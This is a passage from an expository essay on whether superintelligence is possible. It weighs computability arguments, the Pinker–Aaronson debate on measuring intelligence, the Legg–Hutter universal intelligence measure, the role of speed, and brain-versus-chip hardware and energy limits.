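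He therefore models a mind, or a lineage of minds, as an infinite sequence of finite machines. Each machine replaces the previous one and keeps some of its states, so information can pass from one generation to the next. Computer scientists call such a system "non-uniform" because there doesn't have to be a program that generates the sequence. An equivalent model is a Turing machine that interacts with its environment and receives "advice", extra information that can depend on how much input has arrived but not on its content.

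With the right advice, a machine could solve even the halting problem. The advice would name, for each program length, the program that runs longest before stopping. To test a program, the machine runs it alongside the named program of the same length. If the named program has stopped and the tested program is still running, the tested program will never stop. A correct list of such programs exists as a mathematical object, but no algorithm can produce it. Wiedermann shows that systems can solve more and more problems as the amount of advice grows, in hierarchies that have no top. Some levels correspond roughly to human intelligence, and there are infinitely many levels above them.

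He then argues that we should not expect to climb these levels. He places the upper limit of human-level intelligence at a class of problems called Σ₂, which includes problems that a machine can solve only if it may revise its answer. For instance, a machine can handle the halting problem by answering "no" at first and switching to "yes" if the program stops. It always settles on the right answer, but as long as it is answering "no", nobody can be sure that answer is final.

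Faster hardware hardly helps with the general form of such problems. Wiedermann's example is the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. With five states the number is 47,176,870, and with six it is more than 10²⁸⁷⁹. As the number of states increases, the answer eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate, so even exponential growth in computing power would soon be useless. The right advice would solve the problem, but the proof that higher levels exist gives no method for obtaining it, and no realistic one is known.

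Wiedermann concludes that machines will not solve problems qualitatively different from those humans can solve. But he expects future machines to handle the problems we can solve in principle "substantially faster and more reliably than humans". This is a large concession, because those problems include designing every drug, bridge and computer that people could ever design. Yampolskiy points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that there are plenty of solvable problems at all levels of difficulty.

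The hierarchy's connection with actual minds is also doubtful. Its levels classify the behaviour of infinite sequences, but only finitely many finite machines run in any finite period, so nobody could find out a person's or a machine's level by watching it for a century. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its own model, where finite experiments can help researchers choose a suitable oracle but cannot determine the oracle's level. If two systems could be on different levels and yet do exactly the same things for as long as either exists, their levels are not what we are asking about when we ask which is more intelligent.

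### Could the gap between chimpanzees and humans recur?

People who expect superintelligence often say that it will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. If universality is what separates us from chimpanzees, this comparison must be wrong, because no mind can be more universal than ours.

Aaronson holds a version of this view. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepts that superintelligent machines are compatible with the known laws of physics, although he expected them to be a very long way off. But he finds it hard to believe that we would understand them no better than dogs understand us. He argues that there is "a ceiling to computational expressive power", so no machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond simple devices with fixed memory. A person who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, he says, but we could still understand what happened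 by replaying it in "extreme slow motion".

At that ratio, one hour of the fast person's thought would take us about fourteen months to follow in slow motion. Someone who did nothing else for eighty years would get through about 70 hours of it. Aaronson's view therefore allows one mind to be overwhelmingly superior to another in practice.

The difference between dogs and people may also have little to do with computational expressive power. Both have finite brains, so neither is strictly universal. If we ignore memory limits, a dog's neurons may well be as suitable as ours for building a universal computer. Dogs seem to lack the right organisation and enough capacity to run it. Since the limit on what computers can compute does not explain why people are so much more intelligent than dogs, it can't rule out minds that are much more intelligent than people.

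The writer Magnus Vinding makes a better argument in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, based on history instead of computability. He points out that chimpanzees do better than humans at some mental tasks, including certain tests of working memory. The large differences between the species are that humans have symbolic language and improve on the inventions of earlier generations. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences. A species can go from having no physics to having some only once, and later improvements in physics, however valuable, are less fundamental.

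Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas we have sciences that describe many possible kinds of mind. The writer Ramez Naam considers a computer built from all the matter in the solar system. We could not predict its thoughts, but we can already calculate limits on its computing power. We also know that signals between such computers in different star systems could not travel faster than light, while chimpanzees know nothing comparable about us.

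This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligent machines would be *completely* incomprehensible, but a weaker reason to deny that there are further zero-to-one steps. Before language existed, no animal could have known that it lacked language, and we may likewise lack some ability that we can't identify. Deutsch would reply that explanation has no such successor, but that conjecture is what is in dispute.

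Vinding also emphasises that early humans had roughly our potential to learn science but lacked the culture needed to do so. The gap between us and chimpanzees therefore grew mostly because people exchanged knowledge over thousands of years. He argues from this that a cleverer individual machine would not suddenly far surpass everyone else. However, the same history shows that a fairly modest difference between brains can lead to an immense difference in achievement once it allows knowledge to accumulate. Chimpanzees raised among people hear language every day and still do not learn physics. Machines that could exchange everything they had learned, without years of schooling, might accumulate knowledge much faster than we do.

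A superintelligence doesn't have to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Chalmers's AI++ does require a gap of that sort, but a system could meet the less demanding definition of superintelligence even if we could follow all of its thoughts. Similarly, a good amateur chess player can understand a grandmaster's explanation of every move after a game but will still lose the next game.

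## In what sense can one mind be clearly superior to another?

A grandmaster is clearly superior to an amateur at chess, because the grandmaster nearly always wins. The comparison premise requires a meaningful sense in which one mind can be clearly superior to another across nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts computationalism but doubts that such a sense exists, and he debated the question with Aaronson in the summer of 2022.

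### The exchange between Pinker and Aaronson

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay by Pinker and Aaronson's reply. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. For example, the same basketball tactic is intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, and it may work under one league's rules but not another's. Pinker infers that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He therefore expects better and better gadgets but no superintelligence, and he sees no reason to care whether the best automatic driver would also be a good babysitter.

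Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added equally fast versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies talking to one another. He thought these AIs would soon leave humans little intellectual work except understanding and carrying out their proposals, which he considered enough to call them superintelligent.

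A second round followed in July. Aaronson writes in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that his friend Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker himself defends *g*, the "general factor" of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a single number that captures much of what such scores have in common. The mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university admission test, have a correlation of 0.72 according to *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, so differences in one score statistically account for about half of the variation in the other. Constantin asked whether *g* might still mean something well beyond the highest human level.

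Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among humans and is irrelevant to AI. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant extremely high IQ scores, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than any human.

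He is right that *g* doesn't provide a scale for machines. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the idea of general intelligence by comparing it to physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, because age, testosterone and exercise affect all of their muscles. But the comparison also shows why the correlations might not carry over to machines, since a crane has a very strong arm and no legs. Even in humans, *g* is incomplete. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer notes in Cato Unbound (2007) that Charles Spearman, who coined the term, found that a single dimension could not explain the correlations among mental tests.

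However, the comparison premise doesn't depend on *g*. A car that is faster, safer, more comfortable and cheaper to run than another is a better car for nearly every buyer, even though "better" doesn't explain how either car works. Pinker's analogy counts against using a rating as an engineering theory, but not against the comparison itself.

Pinker's other analogy was with the word "superpower". We can define a superpower as a combination of abilities such as flight, enormous strength and X-ray vision, and we would recognise Superman if we met him, but no single advanced physiology underlies these abilities. Aaronson answered that Pinker was conflating whether a concept is coherent, meaning that we could recognise an instance of it, with whether it is physically realisable, meaning that the laws of physics permit one. The concept of a perpetual motion machine, for example, is coherent but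 not realisable.

Pinker objected that recognition is a poor test, because someone could claim they would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and its constant distance from the centre. A better test is whether the description contradicts itself, as that of a square circle does. "Outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task" contains no such contradiction. A system could also meet this description without relying on a single mechanism. An aircraft fitted with a crane and an X-ray detector would have several of Superman's powers, and a superintelligence could likewise contain hundreds of specialised parts. The machine and headroom premises address whether physics permits such a system.

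### Driving as a test case

Pinker used driving to show how hard it would be for machines to surpass humans at "everything". The goal is simple and companies had invested heavily, yet he wrote in 2022 that machines that drove better than people seemed "years if not decades away". Aaronson thought the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already close to being as safe as human drivers.

Aaronson's view of the timing has held up better. Waymo's driverless cars now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week and, according to the company's safety data, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable roads. However, some have illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a software recall to fix the problem.

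So the cars are much better than people at avoiding injuries but worse in some situations that most drivers handle easily. To say which drives better overall, we have to weigh these differences against each other, and most people would give injuries far more weight.

Pinker also pointed out that progress in driving had come from engineering aimed at that one problem, and a good safety record on the road is not evidence of ability at anything else. But his broader expectation that each job would need a separate gadget has held up poorly, since a single language model can now answer email, write software and prove new theorems.

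### Superiority at nearly every task

Kelly makes a more sweeping objection than Pinker. As The New Atlantis reports, he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That doesn't follow, because a mind that exceeded ours on every dimension would clearly be smarter, just as a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is clearly larger.

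Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful argument against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. To calculate an overall intelligence score, we would have to divide cognition into types of task, decide how much each type counts and combine the results. They conclude that any such score is arbitrary, because equally reasonable models might give the same system very different scores.

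They are probably right about the number, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need one. If a machine does better than the best humans at every task on a list, it scores higher overall however we weight the tasks. If it scores 20 points higher than they do at every task except one, and 20 points lower at that one, it still scores higher overall as long as that task counts for less than half of the total. Many comparisons between systems will be unclear, because each does better at a large share of the tasks. But a system that was far better at nearly every task would be clearly superior on any sensible weighting.

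Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that lists of tasks usually reflect human interests. People can't detect electric fields in water or communicate by echolocation, so a list based on dolphins' interests might rank us poorly. This would be a serious problem for a theory of intelligence itself. It is less serious here because the definition explicitly refers to tasks that matter, and people who ask whether machines could outthink us usually mean at tasks that matter to people, such as medicine, engineering and politics.

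Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would make. They think this mixture is much more likely than a system that beats us at virtually everything. That is a prediction about which machines will exist, and it would be hard to state unless machines and people could be compared at individual tasks. They also warn against concluding too much from odd mistakes. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. A machine could therefore be clearly superior to us and still make some mistakes that a child would not.

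### Chalmers's argument without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers restated his argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. He replaced intelligence with two specific capacities, called G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that we can create systems with more of it than we have, and increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with still more. H is a capacity we care about that is correlated with G, so a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

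For instance, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. Suppose that each generation of machines programs 10 per cent better than the last. After 49 generations, programming ability will have grown more than a hundredfold. If the correlation is so weak that a hundredfold improvement in scientific reasoning requires a thousandfold improvement in programming, 73 generations are enough. The process only has to continue until the machines are far above us.

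The correlation between G and H is the argument's weak point, because abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines, as Pinker's digit-recalling programs show. Chalmers considers the extent of the correlations an open question, but he replies that the correlation has to hold only for some type of system that we can build, not for every possible mind. He adds that G need not correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the ability to *create* systems that have H. This second reply makes the argument considerably stronger, since engineers who could never have beaten the world chess champion built a computer that did.

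Chalmers warns that how fast intelligence appears to grow depends on the scale used to measure it. If a measure assigns 10, 100 and 1,000 to three successive machines, the growth looks explosive. If we take logarithms, the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, and the growth looks steady. Both measures put the machines in the same order, so we can say that one mind is superior to another without being able to say that it is ten times as intelligent. To judge whether the gap is large, we have to look at what the two minds can do.

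### The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to construct a single scale of intelligence, which Bostrom and Chalmers do not need. They started by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward that indicates how well the agent is doing.

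In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. It receives a dollar if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would learn this from the results.

The measure adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

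Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment μ in a set called E, which contains all the environments that a Turing machine can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
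- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen universal computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

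Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A versatile agent that collects rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores about 0.138, while a specialist that collects 0, 0 and 1 scores about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would rank above it.

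Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. It fits the data, and we reject it because it is needlessly complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* supports the attempt to base intelligence on performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

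Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to find the shortest program that describes the environment. We could try all programs in order of length, but when we found one that worked, some shorter ones might still be running. Because of the halting problem, we have no general way to tell whether they will ever stop and produce the same description. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable". A computer can produce better and better estimates, but we can't in general tell how close they are. A practical test would also have to use a finite sample of the infinitely many environments.

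This is a smaller problem than it seems, because we can sometimes rank two agents without calculating either score. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, its score must be higher. Researchers can also use a measure of complexity that takes running time into account and is therefore computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does this with questions like those in IQ tests. One question, with a complexity of 9, asks for the letter after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Harder questions have higher complexities.

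The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. On a computer where a single bit describes the game of chess, chess would have a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together would have at most 1/2. Deep Blue would score nearly 1/2, as much as an agent that mastered everything except chess. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only very simple reference machines, which would exclude this one, but acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant way to single out the right machine. Their formula therefore doesn't completely escape Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of arbitrariness. However, an agent that is better than another in every environment ranks higher on any reference machine.

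### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics argue that general superiority is mathematically impossible. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, associated with David Wolpert, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

Suppose a predictor sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and must guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, one has 0 after 0, 0 and another has 1, and the same is true for every other beginning. So any rule the predictor follows, whether it looks for patterns or always guesses 0, will be right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

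The theorem is correct, but it applies only if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight. The same reply works for tasks in the real world, which is full of regularities. Unsupported objects fall, and drugs that cured patients last year will mostly cure similar patients this year. A mind that can find and use such regularities will do better here than one that can't, even if it would do worse in a universe where past experience was misleading. If the theorem showed that no machine could be generally superior to us, it would also show that no human is generally superior to a mouse.

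### Is intelligence tied to its situation?

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. According to a commenter on Aaronson's blog, Chollet argues that intelligence is "situational". On this view, the environment is a fundamental part of the mind, and we can understand a problem-solving method only in relation to a specific problem. The commenter adds that humans are good at finding berries, avoiding predators and living in small groups, and slow down when they do anything else.

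No mind succeeds everywhere, so we should specify the situation before comparing two minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nearly all our plans would fail in interstellar space or the deep sea, and that it would be unfair to judge a computer's intelligence by putting it in a desert without a power source. We can still compare a human and a machine by giving them the same patients' records, or the same unsolved equations, and seeing which does better.

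Minds also differ in how well they cope when the situation changes. Legg and Hutter note that if someone altered the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Chollet himself, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, distinguishes success at particular tasks from the ability to adapt to new ones. Human adaptability has taken us from finding berries and avoiding predators to quantum physics. If one mind can be more adaptable than another, it can be superior in a wide range of situations, even though it always needs some situation to work in.

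A superintelligence would still need suitable data, instruments and opportunities to act. A brilliant doctor with no access to patients, laboratories or medical records would discover very little.

### Does speed count?

Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligences are superior to us in different ways. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a month-long experiment would seem to take 83 years. It might partly avoid this slowness by living in a virtual world or being very small.

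Designers can improve a collective superintelligence by adding members or organising them better. It does best at tasks that divide into independent parts. A thousand translators can translate a thousand letters in roughly the time one letter takes, but adding people does little to speed up a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. It need not be better or faster than we are at the things we can already do. In *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, Pablo and Leo add that it must think at least as fast as a typical human, which rules out a mind that has one profound idea every thousand years.

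Several ways of measuring intelligence ignore speed. Chalmers does not count faster thinking by itself as greater intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure counts turns rather than seconds, and the environment always waits for the agent's next action, so Aaronson's fast Einstein would get the same score as the original. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out efficiency by imagining a rat with human-level abilities. We would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

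Whether speed *should* count depends on what we want to know. If we want to know how good a mind's ideas are, we can reasonably ignore how long it takes to produce them. But most tasks that matter have deadlines. A surgeon has minutes to find the source of a bleed, and two laboratories may be racing to make the same vaccine. A faster mind gets better results in such cases, so speed counts towards superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Chalmers himself notes that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

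But speed can't make up for every deficiency. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living". Presumably it wouldn't, because a dog has no language for stating a theory and no way to build on one. Vinge therefore called fast human-like thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He argued that weak superhumanity could still be formidable, since people locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly could easily work out how to escape. But he expected that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a millionfold speedup two weeks would feel like 38,000 years.

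Pinker made a similar point about Aaronson's example. He argued that Einstein did some of his worst thinking about quantum physics and world affairs, and that a faster Einstein would presumably have reached the same mistaken conclusions sooner. He added that scientific progress depends on looking for theories in the right places, which is a matter of quality, not speed. Aaronson replied that his example sped up a mind that already had Einstein's talent for finding those places. This is a good reply for the subjects in which Einstein excelled, but for the others Aaronson needs the rest of his group, whose members could correct one another's mistakes.

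Pinker's best objection is that science also needs experiments, which faster thinking does not speed up. Suppose a research project requires six years of thinking followed by four years of laboratory work. If the researchers think a thousand times faster, the six years shrink to about two days, but the laboratory work still takes four years, so the project finishes only about two and a half times as fast. In pure mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments, the speedup could be close to a thousandfold.

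### Which kind of superiority does the argument deliver?

Computationalism and the machine premise imply only that a machine can equal us. Aaronson reasoned that if the computational theory of mind is true, an AI Einstein is possible in principle, and that "if it's possible, then it can be sped up a thousandfold". But the speedup doesn't follow from the possibility, because in the slow-machine world an emulated Einstein is possible but can't run even at human speed. With hardware much faster than the brain, an emulation becomes a speed superintelligence. With cheap hardware and good organisation, many copies of it could become a collective superintelligence.

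Neither has to use a better way of thinking than the best humans do. Together they could greatly outperform us at nearly all tasks that depend mainly on thought, which would meet Bostrom's standard. But a single fast emulation would not be an AI++ on Chalmers's scale, which does not measure speed.

Quality superintelligence requires a better design. Chalmers argues for this kind of superiority, because he expects each generation of machines to be more capable than the last and not merely faster. Without a single scale of intelligence, though, his argument supports superiority only in capacities that improve along with the ability to design machines. Someone who accepts his conclusion for programming and mathematics can consistently doubt it for wisdom or diplomacy.

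## How far can machine hardware outperform the brain?

The resource route to superintelligence is to run a program as capable as a human mind on hardware much better than the brain. Computer chips already switch about a million times faster than neurons, but a mind running on them would not necessarily think faster than we do.

### Brains and chips compared

Bostrom's 2014 book lists hardware advantages that machines have or could have over brains, including faster components and signals, more components and storage, and greater reliability. Most of the brain figures in the table below come from *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell on the web forum LessWrong. The chip in the table is the B200, an AI processor that Nvidia announced in 2024.

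| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching rate | about 1,000 times a second | 1 to 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second |
| Size | about one litre | from one chip to several buildings |
| Memory | about 10¹⁵ bits | about 1.5 × 10¹² bits per chip |
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | about 1,000 watts per chip |
| Precision | about 5 bits per synapse, with noise | exact digital values, with very rare errors |
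| Copying | not possible at present | routine |

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay on why human intelligence is not a natural stopping point, puts the advantage in signal speed at a factor of four million, because it assumes slower nerves and signals that travel at about the speed of light. On either figure, a machine could be as big as a city and its parts could still exchange signals as quickly as the parts of a brain. A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross the brain, and in that time an electronic signal at half the speed of light travels 150 kilometres.

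Machines are also more reliable. Cannell estimates that a chip with ten billion of the smallest possible transistors, running at an ordinary voltage, would make about two logic errors a month. When a chip breaks down, operators can restart its program elsewhere from a saved state. People tire, sleep and die, while a machine running all 168 hours of the week works more than four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour job, before counting any difference in speed.

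A less obvious advantage is serial depth, the number of steps a system can take one after another. Each major step in the brain takes about a hundredth of a second, so anything we do within a second must take no more than about a hundred steps. A chip can take about a billion steps in that second. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* used the sine function from trigonometry to illustrate why this might matter. A programmer who has only two clock cycles to find a sine must look it up in an enormous table, while one who has 200 cycles can calculate it with almost no memory. Fast hardware may similarly allow ways of thinking that no brain could use.

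The brain's advantages over machine hardware are memory capacity and energy efficiency. It has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and if each stores 5 bits, it holds several hundred times as much data as a B200 GPU. It also uses a small fraction of the power.

### How much computation matches a brain?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt to answer this question. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

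Carlsmith relied mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Cannell gives a simple version of the calculation. If each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses handles a signal once every two seconds, the brain processes 10¹⁴ signals a second. A computer might need one to ten operations per signal, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, since neuroscientists disagree about how much detail matters.

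He also looked at parts of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaled up the computation they require. He gave this method less weight, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. A third method used the physics of energy to set an upper bound.

His fourth method, which he discussed only briefly, measured communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* had estimated that signals cross connections in the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The best supercomputer at the time reached 2.3 × 10¹³ on a comparable benchmark, and Japan's Fugaku has since passed 10¹⁴. So two quite different measures suggest that the largest machines are already in the brain's range.

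Later critics have mostly questioned the width of Carlsmith's range. Cannell accepts the central figure but thinks physics rules out the highest estimates. If the central figure is right, raw arithmetic is no longer scarce, because a single B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

However, these are estimates of how much computation would be *enough*, and a program that worked differently from the brain might need far less, just as a pocket calculator needs far less than the person who uses it. Carlsmith warned that matching the brain also requires sufficient memory, fast access to it, and the right software. Creating that software takes much more computation than running it. One image classifier he cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train.

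### Why a faster clock does not mean faster thought

The brain's neurons all work at the same time, while a simple processor does one operation after another. Matching one second of brain activity might take 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that performed a billion operations a second would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to do them, even though its clock would be a million times faster than a neuron.

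Modern AI chips avoid this problem by performing thousands of operations at once, but they still have to fetch the numbers they work on. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025), the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips, not processing power.

The B200 chip shows how much memory bandwidth can limit speed. The brain's 10¹⁵ bits come to 125 terabytes. Each chip holds 192 gigabytes, so storing a network of that size takes about 650 of them. A chip can read 8 terabytes a second, so reading its whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds. If the network uses every stored value at every step, it can take only about 40 steps a second, compared with roughly 100 in the brain. A single mind running on these chips would then be slower than a person, even though together they can perform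 more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

Most of that arithmetic capacity would sit idle. Engineers can use it by running many copies of the same network together, because once a chip has fetched a value for one copy, it can use that value for the others too. Cannell therefore says that a thousand chips would give us a thousand brain-sized minds at about human speed, rather than one mind running a thousand times faster. He adds that even a million chips would not provide that speedup.

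Cannell may be too pessimistic about the possible speedup. If we spread one network over ten times as many chips, each chip has a tenth as much to read and finishes in a tenth of the time. The gains continue until the chips spend most of their time waiting for messages from one another. A program could also skip synapses that are inactive at a given step, which by Cannell's figures would be more than 99 per cent of them. Today's language models write dozens of words a second, while people speak two or three, though the models probably have far fewer connections than a brain. The speedup could therefore be anywhere from none to a factor of a million, depending on engineering details that the clock rate does not capture.

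### The minimum energy of computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always produces some heat. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two (0 or 1) to one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which relates temperature to energy), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

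Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the minimum for one bit is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain that uses 20 watts spends 20 joules every second. Dividing by the minimum gives

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

The brain cannot erase more bits than this, whatever neuroscientists discover about how it works. Carlsmith used the same principle to argue that matching the brain is unlikely to take more than about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

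The brain may erase fewer bits than the bound allows. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, each one uses about seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit. Part of the difference arises because an operation can erase more than one bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding both erases at most 16 bits, so if each operation erased that many, the brain would still use about 400,000 times the theoretical minimum.

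Nobody knows how to build a practical computer that runs anywhere near the theoretical minimum, which doesn't account for building, cooling or repairing the machine, or for making it fast. The minimum therefore doesn't show that engineers could build a computer 400,000 times as efficient as the brain.

However, Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. If we know that the output of a NOT operation is 1, we know that its input was 0. But an AND operation gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so we cannot tell from a 0 which pair it received. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps like NOT, which have no minimum energy requirement. In practice all computers produce heat, and reversible computing remains a small field, but Landauer's principle sets no absolute limit on how much thinking a computer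 can do per joule.

### Is the brain already as efficient as it can be?

Cannell's essay contains the most detailed case against large improvements in hardware. He argues that a switch using only Landauer's minimum energy would be wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs up to about one electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum. He then treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy for every bit that passes through. On this model, the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. Its synapses need a similar amount, because a single synapse must move some 100,000 charged particles to multiply with 8-bit precision. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a device of its size.

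He thinks this also explains why the brain is slow. With a fixed supply of energy, a designer can have a huge memory that works slowly or a small one that works fast, and a creature that learns from decades of experience needs the huge one. An equally efficient artificial brain would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. At 10 megawatts, a machine the size of a brain with no special cooling would become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

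*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's physics. A computer may need a lot of energy to store a bit reliably, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers need only use 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog method needs about 6,000. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which do not recover the energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

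In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ran a contest for the best technical criticism of the essay, with prizes that Cannell helped to fund. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the results. One participant, spxtr, found that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry a bit using about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed lower bound of 10. Steven Byrnes, a prizewinner, disputed the idea that a signal copies itself from one segment of wire to the next, using energy each time. He argued that on a wire as short as those on a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length at practically the same time. Oldenziel had once given a talk sympathetic to Cannell's view, but he became much more sceptical and thought the model of wires was probably invalid.

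spxtr's example of a coaxial cable shows that the obstacle to making chip wiring a hundred times better is engineering, not a law of physics. It does not show that engineers can overcome that obstacle, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip. Cannell's narrower claim, that conventional chips have limited room for improvement, could still be true.

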